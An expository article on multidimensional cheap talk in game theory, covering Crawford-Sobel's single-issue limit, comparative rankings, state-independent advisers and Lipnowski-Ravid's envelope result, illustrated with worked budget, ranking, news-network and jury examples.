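# Multidimensional cheap talk: how advice on several linked issues gains or loses credibility

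## How a biased adviser can inform, and the limit on a single issue

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, impossible to verify and not binding on anyone. Most advice is cheap talk. For example, a consultant who calls a market promising usually faces no penalty for being wrong. Game theorists study when such talk can still be informative, even though the speaker wants something from the listener and can lie without penalty. The theory of multidimensional cheap talk covers advice on several issues at once.

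Cheap talk differs from signalling, in which a person conveys information through an action that takes money or effort. A lecture from a 2025 course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, illustrates the difference with job applicants. A degree can separate strong applicants from weak ones because weak applicants find it harder to earn. Saying "I am a good worker" does not separate them, because every applicant would say it.

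In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), one informed party advises on one number. Economists and political scientists used the model to explain lobbying and legislative committees, and mostly kept the single number, although few real decisions involve only one. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999), Battaglini recalls the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, when the US House of Representatives had to weigh health against the economy. Supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health, while opponents talked almost entirely about jobs. Battaglini argued that moving from one issue to two changes the results qualitatively.

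### A project and its adviser

A firm must set the budget and schedule of a project but does not know how much money or time the work needs. The manager who will run the project knows both, and a larger budget would give her more staff, more standing and fewer awkward trade-offs. She wants somewhat more money than the firm would choose if it knew what she knows, but not far more than the work needs, because she could then be accused of waste. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes the same conflict between a headquarters and a regional manager who gains from running a larger division, and between a treasury and its spending agencies.

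She is the adviser and the firm is the decision-maker (the "sender" and the "receiver" in most of the literature). The state is a set of facts, one number for each issue, that only the adviser observes. She sends a message, and the decision-maker then takes an action on each issue. The firm knows everything except the state, including how biased its adviser is.

In an equilibrium, the adviser has a rule for choosing messages, the decision-maker has a rule for responding, and neither could do better by changing only their own rule. The decision-maker's beliefs must also fit the adviser's rule, so nobody is fooled. If the adviser says "high" in certain states, the decision-maker takes "high" to mean exactly those states.

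There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser says the same thing whatever the facts and the firm ignores her. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is influential if at least two messages lead to different actions, and fully revealing if the decision-maker learns the exact state.

### The budget on its own

We can leave the schedule aside for now and measure the money the project needs, called the state θ, on a scale from 0 (one million dollars) to 1 (two million). Every value is equally likely. If the firm sets the budget a, its loss is (a − θ)², so its best budget is the average of the states it still considers possible. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is her bias. With b = 1/10, she wants $100,000 more than the project needs.

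If the firm believed every figure it heard, an adviser who knows that the project needs θ would report θ + b and get exactly the budget she wants. The firm can foresee this and subtract b from every figure, but then she does better to add 2b. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in lecture slides titled *Comparative Cheap Talk*, describe the resulting spiral, in which exaggeration and discounting increase each other. Even a small bias sets it off, because an adviser who wants one extra dollar would add that dollar. The adviser is also worse off, since her expected loss is b² + 1/12 when the firm ignores her but would be only b² if she could commit to telling the truth.

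Coarser messages escape the spiral, since an adviser who can say only "low" or "high" cannot exaggerate by a little. Let her say "low" when the state is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The firm responds with the midpoint of the interval it has heard about, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". An adviser whose state is exactly c must find the two budgets equally good, or else advisers just to one side of the cutoff would switch messages. Her ideal budget is c + b, and her loss grows equally fast in both directions, so c + b has to lie halfway between the two budgets:

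c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3. The firm sets 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", or $1.15 million and $1.65 million. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) uses the same numbers. An adviser at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either budget. An adviser who knows that the project needs 0.25 wants 0.35. "Low" gives her 0.20 too little and "high" would give her 0.30 too much, so she truthfully says "low", even though she would like a slightly larger budget.

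The biased adviser's message cuts the firm's expected loss by 63%. When the firm knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, its expected squared loss is L²/12. With no advice, it would set the budget at 1/2 and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With the message, the firm can place the state in an interval of length 0.3 with probability 0.3, or in one of length 0.7 with probability 0.7, so its expected loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

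A smaller bias allows more than two messages. The same indifference condition has to hold at every cutoff, and Jain and Roy show that this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. Since the lengths must add up to 1, an equilibrium with j messages exists only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The firm's expected loss with j messages is 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3.

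| Bias | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

The last row shows the limit on a single issue. As the bias rises to 1/4, the cutoff 1/2 − 2b falls to zero and "low" is no longer used. The adviser with the strongest reason to admit to a low figure is the one whose project needs the bare minimum. She wants a budget of b. The firm would give her 0 if it recognised her and 1/2 if it could not tell her from anyone else. At b = 1/4 the two budgets are equally far from what she wants, and at any larger bias she prefers not to be recognised. Three or more messages require an even smaller bias, so only babbling remains. On the firm's scale, an adviser who wants $250,000 more than the project needs can tell it nothing about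 the budget.

The figure of 1/4 is specific to this case, with equally likely states and squared losses. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that in every equilibrium the adviser reports, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the decision-maker does better when the two parties' preferences are closer, if they play the equilibrium with the most intervals. The theorem still holds, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original existence proof, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct version.

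The proviso about which equilibrium the parties play is harder to dismiss, because babbling remains an equilibrium at every bias and nothing in the model forces the parties away from it. Jain and Roy adopt the usual defence that, before the adviser learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages and so have no reason to settle on a coarser one. That seems reasonable for a firm and an adviser who know each other, but it is still an assumption about how people coordinate. The limit of 1/4 also applies only to direct talk. Jain and Roy note that a neutral mediator who relays the messages less precisely can keep some information flowing up to a bias of 1/2.

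### Adding the schedule

Now the firm also asks how much time the project needs, measured on its own scale from 0 to 1. The state and the action are then each a pair of numbers. The bias becomes a vector, (b₁, b₂), which gives the gap on each issue between the action the adviser wants and the action the firm would want if it knew the state. In the running example, the adviser wants more money but agrees with the firm about time, so her bias vector is (b₁, 0).

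If the two issues are unrelated, the firm can consider the advice on each separately. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) analyzes this case for two independent, uniformly distributed issues with a bias on one of them. Once that bias exceeds 0.25, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser fully reveals the unbiased issue, here the schedule, and reveals nothing about the budget, which the firm has to guess. The firm's expected loss, summed over both issues, falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

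A map helps with the general case. Let the budget run from west to east and the schedule from south to north. The state is a point on the map, and it is also the action that the firm would choose if it knew the facts. The adviser's ideal is that point shifted by the bias vector. The line along which she wants to push the firm is the conflict direction; for an adviser who wants only money it runs due east. If she cares equally about both issues, her loss is the squared distance from the action a to her ideal, and it splits into three parts:

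|a − θ − b|² = |a − θ|² − 2 b·(a − θ) + |b|².

The first term is the firm's own loss and the last is a constant, so the firm and the adviser disagree only because of the middle term. That term does not change when the action moves at right angles to the bias vector, so moving the action in this direction, called the agreement direction, gives the adviser no gain from her bias. For the adviser who wants only money, the agreement direction runs north and south, which is why she can be honest about the schedule.

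Suppose instead that she gains from a longer schedule too, with a bias of 0.3 on each issue. The conflict direction now runs north-east, and the agreement direction runs from north-west to south-east, trading money against time. She reports only the difference between the two needs, so if the project needs 0.6 in money and 0.2 in time, she reports 0.4. The points on the map with that difference average to a budget of 0.7 and a schedule of 0.3, so the firm chooses those. Any other report would lead the firm to choose a different point on the line where budget and schedule add up to 1. Her ideal is (0.9, 0.5), and the closest point to it on that line is (0.7, 0.3), so she has no reason to misreport. With a bias ten times as large, her ideal would be (3.6, 3.2), and the closest point would still be (0.7, 0.3). The firm's expected loss is again 1/12 instead of 1/6, at any size of bias, although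 a bias of 0.3 on either issue alone would leave only babbling. If she only ranked the two needs, the firm would learn just the sign of the difference.

Levy and Razin draw this picture in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* and then explain what it assumes. In the example, the firm stays on the line because the averages happen to fall there, not because it has promised to. The averages fall there because the map is symmetric and every point on it is equally likely. Several things can disrupt this arrangement, or the simpler one in which the adviser is candid about time and silent about money.

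One obstacle is correlation between the facts. Projects that need more time usually need more money, so a firm that hears "long schedule" also raises its estimate of the budget. An adviser who wants a larger budget then has a reason to exaggerate the schedule, even with no bias about time. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) derives bounds on communication when advice on one issue also changes beliefs about another.

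The issues can also be linked through payoffs, when the action on one affects the value of the action on the other. For example, a tight budget does less damage if the schedule is generous. Suppose the adviser's loss is e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the gaps between the firm's actions and her ideals, so that an excess on one issue partly offsets a shortfall on the other. Her bias is 0.3 on money and zero on time, and the two needs are unrelated. The firm doesn't know how much money the project needs, so it sets the budget at 0.5. If the project needs 0.5, the budget is 0.3 below her ideal, and her loss is smallest when the schedule is 0.15 longer than the project needs. She will therefore overstate the time needed, even without any correlation between the needs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh exclude such spillovers from their main model by making each party's payoff a sum of separate payoffs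 from each issue. They discuss cases where this is inappropriate, such as a job contract in which the employer can trade teaching load against research support.

The adviser may also care more about one issue than the other, which Levy and Razin model by attaching weights α₁ and α₂ to the two squared gaps. The conflict direction keeps its slope of b₂/b₁, but the slope of the agreement direction becomes −(α₁b₁)/(α₂b₂). If the adviser is biased on both issues, the agreement direction is at right angles to the bias vector only when the weights are equal. If she is biased on money alone, the weights make no difference, and the agreement direction still runs north and south. But if the adviser with a bias of 0.3 on both issues cares twice as much about money as about time, she reports a difference of 0.53 instead of the true 0.4, because she prefers the resulting combination of decisions on money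 and time.

Unequal weights can distort an adviser's report even when she has no bias. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who agree on the ideal action in every state and disagree only about which errors matter more. This disagreement is harmless if the adviser can report everything, since both want the facts known exactly, but it matters when she has to leave something out. For example, if the adviser who cares twice as much about money has no bias but can report only the difference between the two needs, she understates it, reporting 0.33, because that brings the budget closer to the 0.6 that the project needs, even though it moves the schedule further from 0.2.

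## Ranking issues instead of rating them

The manager with an equal bias on budget and schedule could honestly report the exact difference between the two needs only because the expected total was the same whatever the difference. If most needs are small and a few are very large, a large difference usually means a high total, so an adviser who wants more of everything will exaggerate the difference. With a plain ranking, she says which need is larger but not by how much, so she cannot exaggerate the difference. Chakraborty and Harbaugh call this comparative cheap talk and prove that a ranking can be credible however large the bias on each issue.

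Rankings are easiest to follow when the issues are alike, so suppose the manager now runs two projects and advises the firm on each budget. The two needs are independent, and each has the same scale and probabilities as the single budget did. Her bias is b on both projects. Two random points divide the scale from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the lower need averages 1/3 and the higher one 2/3. If the firm believes her ranking, it gives $1.67 million to the project she puts first and $1.33 million to the other. Lying can only swap the two budgets, so she cannot get the larger one for both projects.

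### Why a swap does not pay

Whether she gains from a swap depends on how the value of a larger budget changes with the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume that both parties' payoffs are supermodular, which means that raising the action is worth at least as much when the fact is high as when it is low. If u(θ, a) is a party's payoff on one issue, then for any two actions H > L, the difference

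u(θ, H) − u(θ, L)

must not fall as θ rises. The parties need not agree on how high the action should be. The manager could want the largest possible budget for every project, as long as extra money is worth at least as much to her in a project that needs more.

The proof for two issues takes one line. Let θ be the higher need and θ′ the lower one. The condition gives

u(θ, H) − u(θ, L) ≥ u(θ′, H) − u(θ′, L), and therefore u(θ, H) + u(θ′, L) ≥ u(θ′, H) + u(θ, L).

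The left side of the last inequality is her payoff from the true ranking, and the right side is her payoff from the swap. With more issues, Chakraborty and Harbaugh build the ranking from the bottom. She cannot lose by ranking the lowest need last, however she ranks the others. The same reasoning then applies to the lowest remaining need, and so on up the list.

The firm must also want to give more to a project with a higher rank. It does, because a higher rank makes high needs more likely and low needs less likely, and the firm's own payoff is supermodular. Finally, the issues must be symmetric, meaning that the payoffs are the same on every issue and exchanging the issues' labels does not change the probabilities. Each rank then brings the same budget whichever project holds it. Without symmetry, one ranking might bring a larger total budget than another, and the manager would choose it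 for that reason.

With squared losses, the cost of a swap is easy to calculate. The true ranking gives the manager a loss of (H − θ − b)² + (L − θ′ − b)², and the false one gives (L − θ − b)² + (H − θ′ − b)². Subtracting the first from the second leaves

2(H − L)(θ − θ′),

which does not contain b. Her bias is a wish for a larger total, and both rankings lead to the same total. If the needs are 0.6 and 0.2, lying costs her 2 × 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.27, whether she wants $300,000 too much for each project or $3 million.

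The condition has to hold for both parties, as an example from Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022) illustrates. Their adviser can tamper with individual messages but has to keep the overall share of each message fixed, so she too can only swap messages. In the example, a used-car dealer has promised to pass 60% of her cars and fail the rest, and 30% of the cars are good. She earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. Buyers gain more from good cars, but the dealer gains only 1 by selling a good car and 2 by selling a bad one, so she does better to pass bad cars and fail good ones. Lin and Liu prove that she cannot credibly convey anything useful. A school with the same share of good students can credibly convey useful information, because it gains more from placing a good student than a weak one.

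Since an equal bias drops out of the comparison, the firm does not need to know how large the bias is. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) derives a rule for contracts from a similar idea. In his example, a school knows that a teacher wants better students to get higher grades, but not whether she is harsh, lenient or inclined to extreme grades. To get the best result it can with the worst possible teacher, the school should fix how many students get each grade and let her rank them. Unlike the firm in cheap talk, the school commits to this grading curve in advance.

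### How much the firm learns

With N independent projects, the needs divide the scale into N + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the project with the jth lowest need gets a budget of j/(N + 1). The firm's loss on a project is the uncertainty that the ranking leaves. Before any advice, the variance of each need is 1/12. The ranking removes the part that appears as differences between the budgets, and the variance of N evenly spaced budgets is (N − 1)/(12(N + 1)). The firm's expected loss per project is therefore

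1/12 − (N − 1)/(12(N + 1)) = 1/(6(N + 1)).

For two projects, this loss is 1/18, a third less than the 1/12 the firm would lose without advice. A credible report of the exact difference would reduce the loss to 1/24, so ranking alone achieves two-thirds of that reduction.

The firm learns more about the projects at the top and bottom of the list than about those in the middle. With five projects, formulas in the lecture notes *Order Statistics from a Continuous Univariate Distribution* give a variance of about 0.020 for the top and bottom places and 0.036 for the middle place.

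If the bias is small, the manager could instead rate each project separately as "low" or "high". At a bias of 1/10, such ratings leave a loss of 0.031 per project, regardless of the number of projects. A ranking leaves a loss of 0.033 per project with four projects and 0.028 with five, so ranking does better when there are five or more. The same calculation gives the following thresholds for other biases.

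| Bias on each project | Loss per project with separate ratings | Fewest projects for which ranking does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.016 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.031 | 5 |
| 1/5 | 0.061 | 2 |
| 1/4 or more | 0.083 | 2 |

The manager and the firm agree on which method is better, at least before she learns the facts, because with squared losses her expected loss per project is the firm's expected loss plus b². At small biases, though, both methods are equilibria, so the parties still have to coordinate on one.

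As the number of projects grows, a complete ranking comes close to revealing every project's need. With 99 projects, the typical error in a budget is about $41,000, compared with $289,000 without advice. When there are many independent projects, the share that need less than any given amount will almost certainly be close to what the firm can calculate in advance. A project with the 700th lowest need out of 1,000 therefore needs about 0.7, or $1.7 million. If needs are not uniformly distributed, the firm can estimate a project's need from the corresponding percentile of their distribution. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that both parties' average payoffs approach what they would get if the firm knew every need exactly.

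Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) obtain a related result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* for groups whose members have private preferences. The group faces many independent copies of one decision, and each member must report each preference about as often as it is expected to occur. With enough copies, the efficiency lost in getting people to be truthful becomes negligible.

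Both results rely on independence. Suppose instead that each project's need is the sum of a common factor, such as the price of materials, and a part specific to that project. A change in the common factor moves every need by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If both parts are uniform between 0 and 1/2, the common factor accounts for half of the variance, and that half would remain even after the firm heard a ranking of a million projects. The firm would know almost exactly how much more one project needs than another, but not whether all of them need less than they appear to. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make the same point about a stock analyst, whose ranking can reveal how each stock will do relative to the market but not whether the market will rise or fall. A message that every stock is worse than it looks is about a single number, so an analyst who wants all prices to rise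 has the same credibility problem with it as any adviser on one issue.

### Partial rankings

An adviser can also sort the issues into groups without ranking them within each group. If the parties fix the size of each group in advance, misplacing an issue again means swapping it with another, so under the same conditions every partial ranking is an equilibrium. A stock analyst's "buy" and "sell" lists may work this way, even though they look like separate ratings. A "buy" would then be credible because the analyst has to put other stocks on the "sell" list.

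The firm would always choose the complete ranking, since it can ignore information it does not want. With squared losses, the manager prefers the complete ranking too, but in yes-or-no decisions the adviser may do better with a partial one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a professor recommending students to an employer. Each student's ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the employer hires anyone whose expected ability is above 3/5. The professor wants every student hired, and her gain from each hire equals that student's ability. Praise for individual students is useless, since she would praise all of them. Without information, the employer expects each student's ability to be 1/2 and hires nobody.

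Suppose the professor has three students. After a complete ranking, the employer expects abilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and hires only the best. If she instead names the top two without saying which is better, the employer expects 5/8 from each and hires both. The professor's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 5/4, while the employer's expected surplus over the threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.05. With very many students, the employer hires about 40% after a complete ranking, but 80% if the professor puts the top four-fifths in one group.

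Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that their model could explain why some leading business schools withhold grades from employers and why elite colleges inflate them. In the model, a college with a stronger class can put a larger share of its students in the top group. This is consistent with grade inflation at elite colleges, but they do not test the explanation against data on grades, and colleges have other reasons to give high grades.

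Sometimes a partial ranking is the only credible one. An employer may have its own information, such as from interviews. If the professor expects her best student to interview well and get a job anyway, she may move a weaker student up the list. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that, in the settings they study, some partial ranking that divides the issues into two groups remains credible despite this private information if there are enough issues.

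### When the issues differ

Real issues are rarely identical, and the adviser may have a favourite. If a professor favours students in her own field, an employer has reason to doubt her when she ranks them above others, but it can still trust her order within each field. Comparing unlike issues requires an adjustment. An adviser with a strong bias towards the first issue might credibly say whether the second need is more than twice the first, even if she could not credibly say which is larger. If it isn't, she can just say "the first is larger", and the decision-maker can understand this to mean that the second may be up to twice as large.

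Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, for two issues, small enough differences in preferences or probabilities almost never prevent this kind of communication. In the symmetric equilibrium, the actions after each message solve a set of equations. If the payoffs change slightly, the solution usually moves slightly instead of disappearing. A tiny change in the adviser's payoff is enough to remove the exceptions.

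The theorem does not specify how small the differences must be, but the two-project example gives an idea. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.4 on the first project and 0.3 on the second, with equal weights. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's formula for this case implies that she says "the second needs more" only if it needs at least $255,000 more than the first. After that message, the firm budgets about 0.25 for the first project and 0.75 for the second. After the opposite message, it budgets about 0.60 and 0.40. The $255,000 adjustment is two and a half times the difference in bias, but the firm's loss per project rises only from 0.056 to 0.059. A constant adjustment like this works as long as the biases differ by less than 1/2.

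When the biases differ more, the adviser must also change the scale of the comparison. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an example with a bias of 1 on the first issue and 1/4 on the second, where advice on either issue alone would be babbling. When the manager advises on both projects together, she can say whether the second project's need is above or below a threshold, which ranges from 0.16 to 0.27 depending on the first project's need. If she says it is above, the firm sets the second budget at 0.61 instead of 0.11, but the first at 0.49 instead of 0.54. This small cut deters her from exaggerating the second need, because she wants far more for the first project than she gets and so minds losing even a little. The firm's expected loss on the second project falls by half, although it learns almost nothing about the first.

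Differences in how much the adviser cares about each issue can be more damaging. If her bias is 1/2 on both projects, she can make an informative comparison as long as one matters less than three times as much to her as the other. At a bias of 1, the limit falls to five-thirds. Suppose her bias is 1 and the first project matters twice as much to her. If the firm believed a plain ranking, she would rank the first project higher in 94% of cases, because money there is worth more to her almost whatever the needs are. Once the firm allowed for this, it would respond to "the second needs more" with a budget of about 0.08 for the first project and 0.83 for the second. That would leave the first project so far below the budget she wants that she would never say it, and the comparison would convey no information.

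Credibility also depends on the exact form of the adviser's payoff. Suppose a professor's gain from raising a student's wage is proportional to the student's ability, so she gains nothing by promoting a student with no ability. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that, with two students, some comparison then remains credible however differently she weights them, but it conveys little if the weights differ greatly.

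A ranking can also fail when the adviser has no favourite, if one option looks better when recommended than the other does. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a board that can fund one of two projects or keep its money. The adviser values the projects as the board does, but gets nothing if the board funds neither. The first project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second 4 or 6. If she always recommended the better one, the board would know that a recommended first project was worth 7, but would expect a recommended second project to be worth only 5 on average. If keeping the money is worth 5.25, the board would then reject the second project every time, and an adviser who foresaw this would stop recommending it.

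In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the adviser panders to the board. When the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 4, she still recommends the first 40% of the time. This makes her recommendation of the second more convincing, because that project is then more likely to be worth 6, and the board accepts it a quarter of the time. Pandering favors the first project, despite its lower average value, because the board judges each project by what it would be worth if it were the better of the two. If keeping the money is worth more than 5.5, the board rejects every recommendation.

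Adding issues can overcome many of these differences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that if the issues are independent and the preferences and probabilities for each issue stay within fixed bounds, some influential communication is always possible when there are enough issues. The bounds let them divide all possible issues into a finite number of types, and the adviser can credibly compare any two issues of the same type. Once there are more issues than types, at least two must share a type.

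In the example with a bias of 1 on every issue, the adviser can compare two issues if the less important one matters more than 0.6 times as much to her as the other. If the issues were listed in order of importance and she could not compare any two neighbours, the second issue would matter at most 0.6 times as much as the first, the third at most 0.36 times as much, and the sixth less than 0.08 times as much. So if every issue matters at least a tenth as much as the most important one, six issues always include a pair she can compare.

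The theorem guarantees one such pair, which may not be the pair the decision-maker most wants to hear about. The number of comparable pairs grows with the number of issues, but the bounds are essential. If each issue matters at most three-fifths as much as the one before it, the adviser may be unable to credibly compare any two issues, even in an infinite list. Independence is also essential, since Levy and Razin show that large biases can prevent informative advice when the issues are correlated and differ from one another.

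## Advisers who want the same outcome whatever the facts

The manager who ranked her projects cared about which of them needed more money, but some advisers have state-independent preferences, which means that they rank the decision-maker's actions the same way whatever the facts are. A salesperson on commission wants the sale whether or not the product suits the customer, and a defence lawyer wants an acquittal whether or not the client is guilty. When there is only one issue, an adviser who always wants a higher action cannot be believed.

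*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) proves that such an adviser can always say something credible when there are two or more issues. Unlike their earlier results on rankings, this one does not require the issues to be similar or independent. It does require the decision-maker to know exactly how the adviser trades one issue off against another, and later work has shown how much the result depends on that knowledge being exact.

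### Turning the dividing line

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's first example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Let θ₁ and θ₂ measure their seriousness from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. The audience's estimates, a₁ and a₂, are the expected values of θ₁ and θ₂ given the network's message. Any scandal brings in viewers, but the network also has a partisan reason to play up the first one. Its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, whatever the values of θ₁ and θ₂.

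A plain ranking fails here. If the audience believed the ranking, "the first is worse" would lead to estimates of (2/3, 1/3), worth 3 to the network, and "the second is worse" would lead to (1/3, 2/3), worth 2. So the network would always say that the first is worse.

On a map of the possible facts, with θ₁ running east and θ₂ running north, the ranking divides the map along the diagonal. Any other straight line through the centre would also cut the map in half, and the network could say which half contains the truth. As the line turns about the centre, the two estimates change smoothly. After half a turn, the line is back where it started but the two messages have swapped sides, so the message that was worth 3 is now worth 2 and the other is worth 3. The two messages must therefore be worth the same at some angle in between.

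To find that point, let k be the line's slope, between −1 and 1. The average position in each half of the map is then

below the line: (1/2 + k/6, 1/4 + k²/12)
above the line: (1/2 − k/6, 3/4 − k²/12).

Setting the network's payoffs equal gives k² + 8k − 3 = 0, so k = √19 − 4, or about 0.359. The estimates are about (0.56, 0.26) if the network plays up the first scandal and (0.44, 0.74) if it plays up the second. Both pairs give the network a payoff of 2.5, so it has no reason to lie.

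Because the audience corrects for the network's slant, playing up the first scandal raises the estimate of its seriousness by only 0.06 and lowers the estimate for the second by 0.24, which exactly offsets the network's four-to-one preference. As a result, the audience learns mostly about the scandal the network cares less about. Its expected squared error falls by 69% for the second scandal and by 4% for the first.

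The same method works if the adviser wants one estimate high and the other low. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a political campaign with the payoff 4a₁ − a₂, where a₁ is the perceived quality of its own candidate and a₂ that of the rival. The line now slopes downwards at the same angle. An attack on the rival lowers the estimate of the rival by 0.24, but it also lowers the estimate of the campaign's own candidate by 0.06. Praise for its own candidate helps the rival too.

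With more than two issues, the dividing line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the proof uses the Borsuk-Ulam theorem. Let s be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the plane. Let D(s) be the adviser's payoff from saying that the facts lie on the arrow's side, minus her payoff from saying that they lie on the other. Reversing the arrow swaps the two messages, so D(−s) = −D(s). By the theorem, any N − 1 continuous functions with this property, defined on all such arrows in N dimensions, are all zero at some common arrow. The adviser is indifferent when just one function, D, is zero, so with three or more issues there is room for further conditions, such as making the two messages equally likely.

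The argument otherwise requires only that the adviser's payoff is continuous, that every combination of facts is possible, and that the decision-maker's action on each issue equals the expected value of the fact. The plane can pass through any interior point of the map, so there are infinitely many such equilibria. The theory does not predict which one the parties will play.

### More detailed advice

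Once the network has said which half of the map contains the truth, it can divide that half in the same way. The two new estimates are worth the same to the network, and they average to the old one. Since the network's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, each must also be worth 2.5. All four messages are therefore equally good for the network, and it can keep dividing.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an adviser with such linear preferences over N issues can reveal almost everything along N − 1 dimensions. In the scandal example, the possible estimates fill the line 4a₁ + a₂ = 2.5, which runs from (0.375, 1) to (0.625, 0) in the agreement direction, at right angles to the network's weights. The estimate for the second scandal can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but the estimate for the first stays between 0.375 and 0.625. The manager's report of the exact difference between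 budget and schedule depended on the symmetry of the map, but with linear, state-independent preferences this kind of report works for any distribution of the facts.

### Who gains from the advice

The network itself gains nothing, because it would also get 2.5 by staying silent. An adviser's gain from talking depends on whether she prefers extremes to averages. Her preferences are quasiconvex if an average of two estimates is never better for her than the better of the two. In equilibrium, all the estimates she can bring about are equally good for her, and they average to the estimate the decision-maker would have formed without advice. An adviser with strictly quasiconvex preferences therefore does better by talking, and she gains the same amount whatever the facts are. If she strictly prefers averages, she does worse than by staying silent.

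For example, a seller who wants to sell either of two products can gain by giving advice. Each product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of the buyer's alternative to buying, which only the buyer knows. Without advice, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from both products, so the chance of a sale is 1/2. If the seller says which is better, the buyer expects a quality of 2/3 from that product, and the chance of a sale rises to 2/3. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.63 to 0.72.

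When several people act on the advice, it can leave all of them worse off. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a jury in which some jurors care about whether the defendant is technically guilty and others about whether he deserves punishment. The defence lawyer knows how strong the case against him is on each aspect. Each group votes to convict if its estimate of that strength is above a private threshold, and a conviction needs both groups. If the strengths and thresholds are all uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of conviction is the product of the two estimates, which is 1/4 without advice. The lawyer can credibly say on which aspect the case is weaker, in effect conceding that it is stronger on the other. The estimates become 1/3 for the weaker aspect and 2/3 for the stronger, and the chance of conviction falls to 2/9.

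A juror's payoff from a conviction is the strength of the case on her aspect minus her threshold, and her payoff from an acquittal is zero. Any juror deciding alone would benefit from the lawyer's advice, but here the other group also reacts to it and blocks convictions she would have wanted. Each group's expected payoff falls from 1/16 to 1/18. A longer and more informative speech would lower the chance of conviction further and hurt the jurors more.

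The number of listeners also matters in an auction. If a seller says which of an object's two attributes is stronger, and bidders differ in how much they care about each, the object is more likely to go to someone who values it highly, but the remaining bidders compete less. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's uniform example, the expected price with n bidders is 2n/(3(n + 1)), compared with 1/2 without advice, so the seller gains only if there are at least four bidders.

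### The general theory

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) extends the analysis to facts and actions of almost any kind. It assumes only that the adviser's preferences are state-independent and that the decision-maker knows them. In the paper's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will adopt a reform only if he is at least 3/4 sure that it is the good one, and at exactly 3/4 he is indifferent between adopting it and keeping the status quo. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform is adopted, 1 if the first is adopted and 0 if the status quo remains.

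The think tank cannot just tell the truth, because it would always recommend the second reform. But it can make that recommendation less convincing. Suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when the first is good. A lawmaker who hears this recommendation is then 3/4 sure that the second reform is good, and he can adopt it with probability 1/2. The recommendation is therefore worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the think tank. Recommending the first reform is also worth 1, since the lawmaker believes that recommendation completely and always acts on it.

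Lipnowski and Ravid prove that this method works in general. Suppose that under some policy for revealing information, every message is worth at least s to the adviser, and s is at least what she would get by saying nothing. Then some equilibrium gives her exactly s, even if she would not stick to the original policy. She can weaken messages worth more than s until they are worth s, but she cannot improve messages worth less. Under full honesty, either message is worth at least 1 to the think tank, so it can get 1 in equilibrium, and no other policy guarantees it more.

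A graph of the think tank's payoff against the lawmaker's confidence in the second reform has a valley in the middle, where he keeps the status quo. Cheap talk can fill the valley only with a flat surface, up to the height of its lower side, because every message sent must give the think tank the same payoff. The filled-in graph is called the quasiconcave envelope. If the think tank could commit in advance to a rule for what it will say, it could lay a sloping line across the valley instead and get an expected payoff of 5/3. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when the possible facts and actions are finite, almost every adviser either gets her best possible outcome through cheap talk or would gain from the ability to commit.

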